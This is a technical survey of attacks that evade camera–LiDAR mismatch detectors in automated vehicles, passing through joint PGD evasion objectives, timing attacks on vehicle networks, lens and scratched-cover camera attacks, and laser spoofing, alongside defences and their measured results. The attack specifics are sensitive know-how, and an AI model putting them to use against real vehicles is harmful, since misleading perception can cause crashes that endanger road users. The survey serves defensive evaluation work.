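# Physical limits on attacks that evade camera–LiDAR mismatch detection

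## What a mismatch detector checks and what an attacker can change

Automated vehicles find other road users with several kinds of sensor, most often cameras and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Because both record the same stretch of road, software called a mismatch detector, often a trained network, can compare their data and raise an alarm when the two do not seem to describe the same scene. It is meant to catch tampering with what a sensor records.

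An attacker who can edit both the camera and LiDAR data inside the computer may be able to hide the tampering by making them match again. Attackers on a real street rarely have that access. They use paint, projectors, lasers and odd-shaped objects, most of which affect only one of the two sensors. A detector that fails against someone who edits both data streams may still protect a car on the road, depending on what the detector compares and what the attacker can change.

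### What each sensor measures

A camera records colour and texture in fine detail. Each pixel corresponds to a direction, but a single image does not directly show the distance to the surface in that direction. A LiDAR measures this distance by sending out an infrared pulse, timing the echo, and multiplying half the travel time by the speed of light. The distance and the direction of the pulse together give a point in three dimensions, and the points from many pulses form a point cloud.

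In *Vision meets Robotics*, Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe the equipment they used to record the KITTI dataset around Karlsruhe in 2011. KITTI is a standard test bed for both attacks and detectors. Its LiDAR has 64 beams, turns ten times a second, measures distance to within about 2 centimetres and collects roughly 120,000 points per turn. A processed camera image has about half a million pixels, so most pixels have no corresponding LiDAR point.

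Automotive radar transmits a radio chirp, a signal whose frequency sweeps steadily, and multiplies the echo by the outgoing signal (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026, *SoK*). The product contains a beat whose frequency depends on the echo's delay, and therefore on the object's distance. Comparing successive chirps gives the object's relative speed. Radar works well in fog and rain but does not show objects' outlines or directions sharply.

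Comparing camera and LiDAR data cannot reveal a change that only the camera can detect, such as a repainted speed limit. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists traffic signs, lane markings and the colours of traffic lights as things that only the camera can read.

### From a LiDAR point to a pixel

To compare the two data streams, software has to know which pixel a LiDAR point belongs to. For KITTI, Geiger and colleagues give the mapping as a product of three matrices:

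$$y = P\,R\,T\,x$$

Here $x$ is the point in the LiDAR's coordinates and $y$ its place in the image. $T$ rotates and shifts the point from the LiDAR's position to the camera's, $R$ makes a small rotation that lines up the car's several cameras, and $P$ projects the result onto the image. For the reference camera, a point $X$ metres to the right, $Y$ metres down and $Z$ metres ahead lands at

$$u = F\,\frac{X}{Z} + c_u, \qquad v = F\,\frac{Y}{Z} + c_v,$$

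where $F$ is the focal length in pixels and $(c_u, c_v)$ the centre of the image. Calibration means finding all these numbers. The KITTI team did it again after every day of recording, and refined the LiDAR-to-camera step with 50 point pairs that they picked by hand. Timing matters as well: a switch under the spinning scanner triggered the cameras whenever it faced forward, so points off to the side date from slightly before or after the photograph. Even without an attacker, then, the match is never perfect.

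Because the projection divides by $Z$, doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ together moves a point twice as far from the camera without changing its pixel. A check that uses only image positions therefore cannot detect the move. The frustum attack exploits this by placing false LiDAR points along the camera's line of sight to a real object.

Sensor fusion uses the same projection to build one list of surrounding objects. Early fusion combines the sensor data, or features computed from them, before detecting objects. Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and then matches the results, for instance by accepting a pair when the LiDAR box, projected into the image, overlaps the camera box by enough. Neither is a mismatch detector, because fusion has to output a list of objects even when its inputs conflict. In an early-fusion network, the learned weights resolve the conflict in a way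 nobody can inspect. Khan and colleagues call the fusion logic a new dependency because an attacker can target the rule that reconciles the sensors.

### Three levels of comparison

Write $x_c$ for the camera data and $x_l$ for the LiDAR data. Two encoders, $f$ and $g$, turn them into a form that allows comparison, and $d$ measures how far apart the results lie. The detector raises an alarm when

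$$d\big(f(x_c),\,g(x_l)\big) > \tau.$$

Lowering the threshold $\tau$ catches more attacks but also raises the false positive rate, the share of clean inputs that set off the alarm. At KITTI's ten frames a second, a rate of 1% means six false alarms a minute. Detectors differ mostly in what $f$ and $g$ produce.

A mismatch detector can compare raw geometry. Zhang (2022), in *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compares a depth map that a network computes from a pair of cameras with one made by projecting the LiDAR points into the same image. The comparison uses disparity, the sideways shift of a point between the two camera images, which equals $F b / Z$ for a point at depth $Z$ and cameras with focal length $F$ set a distance $b$ apart. A pixel counts as inconsistent if the two disparities differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%. The distance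 $d$ between the two maps is the share of inconsistent pixels. Zhang chooses a false positive rate and then sets the detection threshold $\tau$ from clean recordings.

With its false positive rate set at 1%, the pixel method caught 99.89% of simulated attacks, averaged over every combination of attacked sensors. A baseline that compared detected objects caught at most 65.32%. Zhang did not match the two methods' false positive rates, so the comparison is only approximate. The attacks were also crude. The false LiDAR object measured 2.5 by 1.5 metres at close range, and even the smallest light spot on the camera image was about as tall as the image. The attacks were not designed to keep the two depth maps consistent.

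The 3-pixel tolerance also allows larger depth errors at greater distances. With a focal length of 720 pixels and cameras 54 centimetres apart, moving a LiDAR point at 10 metres about 0.8 metres further away is enough to count as an inconsistency. A point at 50 metres can be moved anywhere between roughly 36 and 81 metres without counting as one.

The encoders can also produce learned features, which are lists of numbers that a network has been trained to make comparable across sensors. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies attackers inside the vehicle's network who make the software pair an image with a LiDAR scan from another moment. Its detector measures the similarity of camera and LiDAR features across three consecutive messages and flags patterns unlike those in clean data. The detector's AUC, the chance that a random attacked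 sample scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.97 on KITTI when the time shift was constant and 0.92 when it was random. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, the figures were 0.99 and 0.88. The random shifts sometimes left the data nearly aligned. Such detectors may not generalize to attacks designed around them, according to the study.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, build the comparison into fusion. Their "odd-one-out" network takes features from $k$ inputs and returns $k+1$ probabilities, one for each input being the corrupted one and one for all being clean. Fusion then gives less weight to the input most likely to be corrupted.

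Finally, $f$ and $g$ can be complete object detectors, with $d$ counting the unmatched boxes. This version is the easiest to understand, but disagreements that occur without an attack affect it badly. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector over the nuScenes validation scenes, with no attacker, and recorded which of them found each labelled object.

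| Labelled objects | Both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |
| Within 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |

Of all objects, 31% were found by only one of the two detectors. With 187,544 objects in 6,019 frames, that makes nearly ten disagreements per frame. A different pair of detectors would give different numbers, and some of these "misses" are boxes that a detector put in slightly the wrong place. Still, a system that raised an alarm for every unpaired box would do so almost constantly. The alarm threshold therefore has to allow for ordinary disagreement, and an attacker can try to keep the mismatch from an attack below it.

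### What the attacker can change

The case for fusion as a defence assumes that an attacker does not, or cannot, attack every sensor at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains that if one source is unaffected, some fusion algorithm can rely on it to defeat the attack. The attacks known at the time fitted this assumption. Stickers and paint misled cameras but barely affected the point cloud, while laser attacks had worked only against LiDAR-based perception. Researchers therefore widely recommended fusion as a general defence. The 2021 paper set out to break the assumption with a 3D-printed object that misleads both sensors.

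Knowing that some algorithm exists does not identify the clean source, and the network in the car may not be that algorithm. Yang and colleagues found that standard fusion models could fail when one of three inputs was attacked, even though the other two carried enough information for the right answer. They expect sensors to fail separately, particularly when the sensors are not physically coupled. Yet in their driving test the three inputs were a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a depth map computed from stereo images, so a real light shining into the cameras could corrupt two of the three.

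The two main kinds of attack on perception are hiding attacks, which make a real obstacle go undetected, and appearing attacks, which make the system detect an obstacle that is not there. The timing study produced both in a driving simulator by replaying old LiDAR data. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed.

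Hardware limits appearing attacks outside the simulator. According to *Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023), a laser can forge only a limited number of points per scan, so a false car close by is usually much sparser than a real one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, add that a false object must be close to trigger hard braking directly, and that forging one within 5 metres remains difficult against modern LiDARs. But a moving false car further away may still trigger hard braking if the vehicle's prediction software projects that the two will collide.

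An unpaired box does not show which kind of attack is under way. If only the camera detects a pedestrian, someone may have forged the pedestrian in the image or removed a real one from the point cloud. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same point about cameras and radar, that disagreement is a sign of abnormal sensing but does not always identify the faulty sensor. Sensors can also disagree when none is faulty. At night a camera can miss an obstacle that the LiDAR records clearly, and *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) notes that a simple check would then discard the correct detection. More sensors help identify the ones under attack. Zhang proves that a car with one LiDAR and $n$ cameras can identify up to $n-2$ attacked sensors, provided that every attack pushes the disparity error over the threshold. A careful attacker would therefore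 try to keep the error below the threshold.

How careful the attacker can be depends on knowledge. A white-box attack assumes that the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. This is less far-fetched than it may seem, since an attacker can buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its software, and some driving systems are open source. An adaptive attack goes further and takes the defence into account. Against a mismatch detector, the adaptive attacker looks for altered data $x_c'$ and $x_l'$ that make perception fail while

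$$d\big(f(x_c'),\,g(x_l')\big) \le \tau.$$

The second condition can make the attack much harder. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) tested a LiDAR defence that uses a segmentation network to score how much each point looks like part of a vehicle. Attackers who knew about the network and tried to fool both it and the object detector never got their false points above an average score of 0.2, compared with 0.73 for real vehicles. This result covers only one attack method against one defence, and a better optimizer might do better. Still, tests without such attackers show only that a detector catches attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

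With physical means the attacker no longer chooses $x_c'$ and $x_l'$ freely. The attacker chooses a shape, a pattern or a signal, call it $\theta$, and the sensors turn it into data $S_c(\theta, v)$ and $S_l(\theta, v)$ that also depend on the viewpoint $v$. The car keeps moving, so the same $\theta$ has to work from 40 metres and from 10, head-on and at an angle. Attack designers deal with this by optimizing over many viewpoints at once:

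$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\,\ell\big(S_c(\theta,v),\,S_l(\theta,v)\big)\Big],$$

where, for a hiding attack, $\ell$ is high when perception still detects the obstacle. The search can take thousands of steps, far too many to drive past a new object each time, so it runs on simulated sensors, and the simulation has to alter the image and the point cloud in ways that one real object could cause. For their printed object, the 2021 team report average success above 95% across approach positions and angles. Viewpoint is therefore an obstacle that optimization can overcome, at least for an attacker with white-box access.

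### Agreement and truth

A mismatch detector tests whether the camera and LiDAR agree. Its score, $d(f(x_c), g(x_l))$, does not include the true scene, so the sensors can agree on something false without being flagged. In *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025), an attacker moves a pedestrian further away in the LiDAR data, but the pedestrian's projection into the image still matches the camera. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) uses simulated spoofing to give both sensors the same nonexistent object. Shared errors also occur without an attack. In the nuScenes counts, both object detectors missed the same 31.2% of labelled objects, and comparing their boxes would not have revealed any of these misses.

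## Test first with an attacker who can edit both data streams

Someone with access to the car's computer can freely choose the altered camera and LiDAR data, $x_c'$ and $x_l'$, so testing against this digital attacker sets an upper limit on what physical attackers could do. Suppose no change of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel and 20 centimetres per LiDAR point can mislead perception without triggering the mismatch detector. Then no physical attack within those limits can either, since the digital attacker could have made the same changes.

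The limit applies only to changes of that size. Paint can turn a white pixel black, and LiDAR spoofing can move a point by many metres, so a test with small digital changes doesn't cover either. A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would work, because the search may have been poor. Even if a digital attack succeeds, it may not be possible to produce the same data from the roadside.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines a general attack in which the attacker picks any set of sensors and adds a limited change to each one's data. The limits have no common unit because camera changes are measured in brightness levels and LiDAR changes in metres. A mask can confine the changes to part of the scene, and the paper treats changes confined to the boxes around cars as closer to physical attacks. However, the mask only controls where the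 data change and does not ensure that paint or a laser could produce those changes.

### One step of a joint attack

Let $F$ be the perception system, $y$ the true contents of the scene, and $L$ a loss that grows as perception gets worse. Digital joint optimization looks for the data that maximize

$$J = L\big(F(x_c',x_l'),\,y\big)\;-\;\mu\,\max\Big(0,\;d\big(f(x_c'),g(x_l')\big)-\tau\Big),$$

while no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon_c$ and no LiDAR coordinate by more than $\epsilon_l$. The second term is a penalty that applies only when the mismatch exceeds the alarm threshold $\tau$. The weight $\mu$ sets how much damage to perception the attacker will give up to avoid an alarm.

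The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the attacker calculates how $J$ changes with every pixel and LiDAR coordinate, moves each value slightly in the direction that raises $J$, and cuts back any change that exceeds its limit. The steps only make perception worse while $d$ is below $\tau$, but once $d$ passes $\tau$, they also bring the two sets of features closer together.

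Write $e = f(x_c') - g(x_l')$ for the difference between the features. A small step changes it by about

$$\Delta e \approx A\,\Delta x_c - B\,\Delta x_l,$$

where the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the camera and LiDAR features respond to small changes in their data. The changes cancel when $A\,\Delta x_c = B\,\Delta x_l$, that is, when both sets of features move by the same amount in the same direction. An attacker who can change only one stream cannot use this cancellation.

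For example, a detector might reduce each stream to a single number and raise an alarm when the numbers differ by more than 0.3. On clean data, the camera gives 1.0 and the LiDAR 0.9. A change to the image that hides a pedestrian raises the camera's number to 1.5, and the difference of 0.6 triggers the alarm. In the next step, the penalty lowers the camera's number to 1.45, and changes to the LiDAR data raise the LiDAR's number to 1.25. Both numbers are still far from their clean values, but the alarm stops because the detector uses only the difference, which is now 0.2.

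Real detectors compare many more numbers. *Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) describes one that detects badly calibrated sensors. It uses two encoders, which produce matching grids of feature vectors for the image and the projected LiDAR points. During training, the loss at each grid position is $D^2$ for correctly calibrated pairs and $\max(0, m-D)^2$ for miscalibrated ones, where $D$ is the distance between the two vectors and $m$ is a chosen margin. Training therefore pulls the vectors together when the sensors are calibrated and pushes them at least $m$ apart when they are not. Against such a detector, the attacker's changes would have to cancel at each grid position. A small classifier makes the final decision from both grids, so a joint attack would use its output in place of $d$. Tahiraj and colleagues trained the system on simulated calibration errors, and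 its accuracy on those does not show how it would handle an attack.

Some detectors also contain discrete steps, such as picking the most likely class for each pixel, which give the attacker no useful gradient. Attackers get around this by optimizing a smooth substitute. If the attack then fails, the detector may be strong, or the substitute may match it poorly.

Attacks that edit both data streams date back to at least 2021. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR perception, describes a method from that year that designs changes to the image and maps them onto the point cloud, for instance through the projection between the two sensors. More recently, the simulated edits in *Cross-Modal Phantom* fooled a fusion model in 85.5% of attempts over 400 KITTI scenes, but that model had no mismatch detector.

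### The odd-one-out network

Yang and colleagues train their odd-one-out network on both clean and attacked data. Let $z$ be the features of $k$ clean inputs, $z_i^*$ the features of input $i$ after an attack, and $z_{-i}$ the features of the others. Training minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log o(z)_{k+1} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log o(z_i^*,\,z_{-i})_i\Big],$$

where $o(\cdot)_j$ is the network's $j$-th probability. The first term rewards the network for recognizing clean data, and each term in the sum rewards it for identifying the attacked input. New attacks against the current model supply the corrupted examples throughout training, while the encoders that compute the features stay fixed.

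The probabilities then control the fusion. The model contains $k+1$ small fusion networks, $e_1$ to $e_{k+1}$. Each of the first $k$ leaves out one input, and the last uses all of them. Their outputs are combined as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k+1} e_i(z)\,o(z)_i,$$

so if the network is confident that the camera is corrupted, the result comes mostly from the fusion network that ignores the camera.

This worked well on KITTI with camera, LiDAR and stereo inputs. Standard fusion's average precision for cars fell from 93.5 on clean data to between 1.6 and 14.3 under attack, depending on which input was attacked. With the odd-one-out network, it was 90.6 on clean data and between 85.1 and 89.8 under attack. When Yang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one, precision under attack fell to between 1.1 and 17.9, so the robustness came from comparing the inputs.

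The network recognized clean data 96.2% of the time. It correctly identified attacks on the camera 93.5% of the time, on the LiDAR map 98.2% and on the stereo map 98.0%. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A version that compared the boxes and confidence scores from separate object detectors did worse in all four cases, at 86.8% to 94.4%. Features apparently contain useful context that the boxes lack.

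The attacks were adaptive in that they used full knowledge of the model, including the odd-one-out network. PGD could change each input value by up to 16/256 of its range over ten steps. The attacks maximized only the detection error. Fooling the odd-one-out network would often have helped increase that error, since the network controls the fusion, but the attacks had no separate term for keeping its "all clean" probability high.

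Yang and colleagues also changed only one input at a time, and the network has no output for two corrupted inputs. If an attacker changed two of the three inputs to agree with each other, the clean input might look like the corrupted one, and fusion would discard the only unaltered data. With just a camera and a LiDAR, there is no majority. They limited their experiments to three inputs and left physical attacks and attacks on several inputs to future work.

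### Training on joint attacks

One possible remedy is to train on attacks that change both sensors' data. Wang and colleagues tried this on fusion models that detect objects in the image, using driving data from Waymo and KITTI. Without extra training, fusion was more accurate than either sensor alone and more robust to attacks on one sensor.

Training against attacks on a single sensor often backfired. For the early-fusion model, training on whole-image attacks cut mean average precision on clean Waymo data from 0.361 to 0.200 and made the model more vulnerable to attacks on the LiDAR. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to an unrealistically strong attacker. After such training, for example, one model's box around a car was much too large.

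Joint training avoided some of these problems but improved robustness only slightly. Early fusion resisted changes to the whole image or point cloud somewhat better than before. But when the LiDAR changes were confined to cars, all the jointly trained fusion models did worse than the originals. Joint training that used only changes inside the cars' boxes almost always worked better than the other kind of joint training, even against attacks on the whole input.

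These results provide little evidence about joint attacks, because every evaluation attacked only one sensor. They suggest that adding joint attacks to a mismatch detector's training may not be enough to make it robust, though a detector might respond differently because fusion models perform a different task.

### Changing only the timing

The timing attacks described earlier do not change the content of either stream. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) describe one such attack, DejaVu, in *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving*. The software normally pairs each image with the LiDAR scan whose timestamp is closest. DejaVu either puts the sensors' clocks out of sync or alters the timestamps, so that an old scan arrives with a current timestamp.

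Delaying the LiDAR by a single frame reduced the average precision of car detection by up to 88.5%. Object tracking depended more on the camera, and a three-frame camera delay reduced its accuracy by 73%. Precision also falls when an outdated box is slightly out of place, so the drop doesn't mean that the same share of cars went undetected. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the vehicle travels 1.4 metres per frame. If the box around a parked car 4 metres long is shifted by that distance, it has a 48% overlap with the correct box, below the 70% that KITTI requires. An error of that size can still matter for braking.

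*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, classifies DejaVu as a digital attack. The attacker needs access to the car's internal network, which Shahriar and colleagues say they could get through a physical connection, a remotely exploited system such as the infotainment unit, or a component compromised during manufacturing. With that access, the attacker no longer faces the limits on physical attacks, so the attack works from any viewpoint and in any weather, and the attacker can delay data from both sensors at once.

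The same team designed a detector, AION, to catch such attacks. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it compares the content of the messages without relying on their timestamps. AION takes camera and LiDAR features from existing encoders, and a further network converts them into lists of 256 numbers, $r_C^{(i)}$ for image $i$ and $r_L^{(j)}$ for scan $j$. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

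$$S_{ij} = \frac{r_C^{(i)}\cdot r_L^{(j)}}{\|r_C^{(i)}\|\,\|r_L^{(j)}\|}.$$

The network learns by contrastive training, which makes matching pairs similar and other pairs dissimilar. Its loss is

$$\sum_i (S_{ii}-1)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\lambda_{ij}\,\max(0,S_{ij})^2, \qquad \lambda_{ij}=\tanh\!\big(|i-j|/s\big).$$

The first sum pushes the similarity between an image and the scan from the same moment towards 1. The second penalizes similarity between an image and a scan from another moment. The weight $\lambda_{ij}$ is smaller for moments close together, because neighbouring frames look alike, and $s$ sets how fast the weight grows with the time between them.

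To check the timing, AION keeps the features from three recent moments and fills a 3-by-3 table with the similarity between each image and each scan. Dynamic time warping then finds the path from the oldest pair to the newest with the highest total similarity, $\phi$. Each step moves forward in the images, the scans or both. On clean data the high values lie on the diagonal, and $\phi$ should be about 3. The anomaly score is $3-\phi$. If the LiDAR lags, the best matches move off the diagonal, $\phi$ falls and the score rises.

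AION's average AUC was 0.9493 for attacks on the camera's timing and 0.9495 for attacks on the LiDAR's. For joint attacks, it was 0.9195 across five of the seven timing patterns and would be about 0.75 across all seven. The table gives AION's results when both streams were under attack, including the share of time windows it caught with the false positive rate below 1%.

| Pattern applied to both streams | AUC, KITTI | AUC, nuScenes | Caught, KITTI | Caught, nuScenes |
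|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame repeated | 0.13 | 0.10 | 6% | 0.3% |
| Frames in reverse order | 0.52 | 0.51 | 100% | 0.9% |
| Short freezes with gaps | 0.87 | 0.94 | 27% | 33% |
| Random older frames | 0.91 | 0.94 | 34% | 37% |
| Random delays | 0.91 | 0.91 | 30% | 29% |
| Delays that follow a processor's task schedule | 0.90 | 0.94 | 30% | 36% |
| Slowly growing delay | 0.93 | 0.94 | 64% | 42% |

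An AUC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing and means that AION usually rated the frozen data as less suspicious than clean data. The path calculation probably explains this. When both streams freeze, all nine similarities are close to 1, so the path can pass through five cells instead of three and reach a total near 5, which gives a score of about −2. Ten frozen frames at KITTI's frame rate leave the car's view up to 0.9 seconds out of date, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 metres in that time.

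The detection rates are also much less impressive than the AUCs. Averaged over all patterns and both datasets, AION caught 40% of windows when only the camera was attacked and 42% when only the LiDAR was. Shahriar and colleagues call these rates preliminary and point out that some windows within an attack contain only slight misalignment. One KITTI figure is puzzling, because a detector that catches 100% of reversed frames at that false positive rate should have an AUC above 0.99, not 0.52. The detection rates use a rescaled similarity table, which may explain the difference.

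None of the joint attacks was optimized against AION. Shahriar and colleagues used preset patterns, each lasting 10 frames out of every 25, and in most of them deliberately delayed the camera and LiDAR by somewhat different amounts. An attacker trying to evade AION would delay both streams equally. This attacker would not need the optimization described above, because equally delayed streams already agree.

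Shahriar and colleagues suggest also checking motion sensors or the car's control signals. A frozen scene would then conflict with signals showing that the car is moving, although an attacker on the internal network might alter those signals too. They also note that many systems built on ROS 2, a common software framework for robots and automated vehicles, do not authenticate messages by default. An attacker who can rewrite the content of messages as well as their timestamps could carry out the full joint optimization. Securing the network would address this more directly than improving the mismatch detector.

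### Attackers who know about the check

No published study seems to have optimized changes to both streams against a learned camera–LiDAR mismatch detector, so the view that these detectors are brittle is an inference from other detectors. Much of the evidence comes from image classification, where an attack called Orthogonal PGD fooled several leading methods for detecting altered images. Results from tests on driving data are less clear.

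Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, tested a check that uses only a camera. It compares edges across the image and two outputs computed from it, a depth map and a map of object classes, and raises an alarm only if at least two of the three pairwise comparisons fail. Their adaptive attack, which like the joint objective had one term for damaging the outputs and another for keeping the edges consistent, hardly helped the attacker. On KITTI, at a false positive rate of 5% and a perturbation strength of 8, the detector caught 74% of ordinary attacks and 76–77% of adaptive ones. Orthogonal PGD evaded detection a little more often at that strength, with 62% caught, but the detector caught 99% at twice the strength.

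Klingner and colleagues conclude that knowing about the detector does not let an attacker fool it. But an attacker could evade it by making smaller changes. At strength 4, the detector caught only 26–28% of attacks on both outputs, whether or not the attacks took it into account, and PGD at that strength could already do a lot of damage.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports a more successful adaptive attack, again on a camera-only check. The check runs two models on the same image, one that draws boxes around objects and one that outlines them, and scores how many of their detections match in location and label. The average score was 0.91 for clean images and 0.34 when an attack targeted both models without trying to make them agree. Adding a term for agreement to the attack loss raised the score to 0.52. The detector's AUC was still 0.95, but it fell as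 the attack gave more weight to agreement, and the paper notes that a better-designed loss might make the attack more effective.

Two differences suggest that a joint attack on a camera–LiDAR detector would go further. Klingner and colleagues' check compares outputs with the image itself. Small changes leave most of the image's edges in place, so outputs that agree with it also tend to be correct. In the two-model check, a single set of pixel changes has to steer both models. With a camera and a LiDAR, the attacker can choose separate changes for each encoder, which makes the condition $A\,\Delta x_c = B\,\Delta x_l$ easier to satisfy. But the changes that restore agreement might also undo some of the damage to perception, and an experiment is needed to determine which effect is larger.

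The two-model attack also did far more damage than many attackers would need. It cut the box detector's average precision from 29.8 to 1.2, disrupting almost the whole scene. Hiding a single pedestrian could be enough to cause a crash, but it may barely change a score that covers the whole image. If both models find the same 20 objects, the score is 1. Removing one object from one model's output lowers it only to 0.97, which is still higher than the average for clean images. If both models miss the object, the score stays at 1. A joint test should therefore include attacks on single objects and report how often the object disappears without an alarm.

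## List which sensors each physical channel reaches

A physical attacker can't choose the camera and LiDAR data separately, because both follow from the same action $\theta$. Let $\Theta$ be the set of all actions an attacker can carry out. From viewpoint $v$, the attacker can produce only the pairs in

$$\mathcal{R}(v)=\big\{\big(S_c(\theta,v),\,S_l(\theta,v)\big) : \theta\in\Theta\big\}.$$

This is the attacker's reachable set. It excludes most of the pairs available to a digital attacker, partly because a physical attacker can choose far fewer numbers. A single KITTI frame contains nearly two million colour values and point coordinates, but in one of the attacks below, which scratches a camera's cover, the attacker chooses only four numbers.

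Many physical channels change only one stream, which rules out the cancellation that a joint attack relies on. An attack through such a channel stays below the threshold $\tau$ only if the features barely respond to it, or if the ordinary disagreement between the streams is far enough below $\tau$. A channel aimed at the LiDAR may also change the image, which can either expose the attack or help to hide it.

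The reachable set is not fixed, because it grows as equipment improves.

### Paint and projected light

Paint, stickers and posters change the colours a camera records but don't move the surface, so the LiDAR still measures the right distance. They may change the strength of the echo, which depends on how well the surface reflects infrared light. Some LiDAR software uses echo strength to detect objects, but a mismatch detector that compares only positions would not detect the change.

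Patterns on surfaces can cause large errors in networks that estimate depth from a single image. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier physical tests in which a camouflage texture shifted a car's estimated distance by 10.4 metres, and in which patches on a vehicle caused average errors above 6 metres in real driving video. Such estimates would disagree with LiDAR measurements. Stereo cameras are harder to mislead this way because a sticker lies on the real surface. Stereo depth should therefore stay correct and agree with the LiDAR, even if an object detector no longer recognizes the car, and a check of raw geometry would find no mismatch.

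An attacker can closely control a printed pattern, which works unattended for as long as the surface is in view. Projected light gives less control because it can brighten parts of an image but can't darken them. It also needs someone to keep the equipment running. He and colleagues cite attacks that project ghost images, change the apparent colour of traffic lights with a laser, or bounce infrared light off road signs. Another attack, DoubleStar, shines two bright lights at a pair of stereo cameras to create a false depth, so stereo depth is less secure against light than against paint.

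A LiDAR responds to light near its own laser's wavelength, so visible light usually has little effect on it. Infrared light may affect both the LiDAR and the camera. The attack on road signs works because some cameras register infrared, so a laser aimed at a LiDAR might also leave a bright spot in a nearby camera's image. A spoofing test has to record the camera images to check for this.

### Lenses and scratches

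An attacker with brief access to a parked car can alter the camera itself. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, placed an extra lens a few centimetres in front of the camera. A concave lens makes objects look smaller, and networks that judge distance partly by size then place them too far away. For distant objects, and ignoring the camera's own short focal length, their optical model reduces to

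$$\frac{Z'}{Z}\approx 1+\frac{s}{q},$$

where $Z$ is the true distance, $Z'$ the apparent one, $s$ the gap between the two lenses and $q$ the focal length of the added lens, taken as a positive number. With a gap of 5 centimetres and a focal length of 50 centimetres, everything appears about 10% further away. Tests on a smartphone camera and a prototype vehicle produced average depth errors of 11.48% with concave lenses and 29.84% with convex ones, which make objects look closer.

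The LiDAR data do not change, but if the image shrinks by that much, an object 400 pixels from the centre moves about 36 pixels inwards and the LiDAR points no longer land on it. This would look like bad calibration, so the calibration detector that Tahiraj and colleagues built might catch it, although its alarm would not show that someone had tampered with the camera. A lens that covers only part of the image would cause a more local error.

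A scratch is harder to notice. He et al. engraved fine lines on a camera's transparent cover. When a bright, compact light such as a headlight shines through a line, it spreads into a streak across the image. The attacker chooses the angle and position of each of two scratches, and the lights in the scene determine where the streaks appear. On nuScenes images, the best simulated scratches made depth networks place target vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. Random scratches had much smaller effects.

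The attack also worked on real cameras. He and colleagues mounted two cameras together, one behind a clean cover and one behind a scratched cover, while a white SUV drove towards them. The scratch had the largest effect when the car was 15 to 30 metres away. In the strongest case, a depth network placed the car at about 26 metres instead of 20. In the night test with the car's lights off, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by only 0.1% for that network and 1.6% for an object detector.

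Zhang's 3-pixel tolerance gives a rough estimate of which depth errors a LiDAR check would detect. With the focal length and camera spacing used earlier, a car at 20 metres has to appear at least 3.7 metres further away to count as inconsistent, so a check with this tolerance would detect the 6-metre error. It would miss the average shifts in the three object detectors tested on nuScenes, which were at most 8.5%, or 1.7 metres at that distance.

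Headlights can also make a camera and LiDAR disagree without an attacker. When ordinary headlights pointed straight at the cameras, the object detector missed the car in every frame from the scratched camera and in 6.1% of frames from the clean one. With high beams, it missed the car in every frame from both. A LiDAR would still record the car, so the two sensors would conflict in the same way with or without a scratch. Raising a mismatch detector's threshold to tolerate headlight glare would also make this attack harder to detect.

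A second camera doesn't necessarily help. He and colleagues put a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera and a clean cover over the other. In the area of the resulting streak, the stereo camera measured a continuous surface about 2 metres away, although the real surface was 21 metres away. One bad image can spoil the comparison between the two, and a single clean image isn't enough to correct it.

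A LiDAR would expose an error this large. With the KITTI-like cameras used in the earlier calculation, the disparity would be wrong by about 176 pixels. But according to Zhang's result, a car with one LiDAR and two cameras can't be sure of identifying even one attacked sensor, so the alarm would not show which sensor to trust. The stereo test used one scene, and He and colleagues left checks against LiDAR or radar to future work. They also have not tested cameras behind a windscreen, where the glass is further from the lens and would form a different streak.

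### LiDAR spoofing by laser

A spoofing laser sends infrared pulses into the LiDAR's receiver, which cannot ordinarily distinguish them from real echoes. To create a false object, the attacker needs to know when and in what order the LiDAR fires. A timing error of one nanosecond moves a false point by 15 centimetres.

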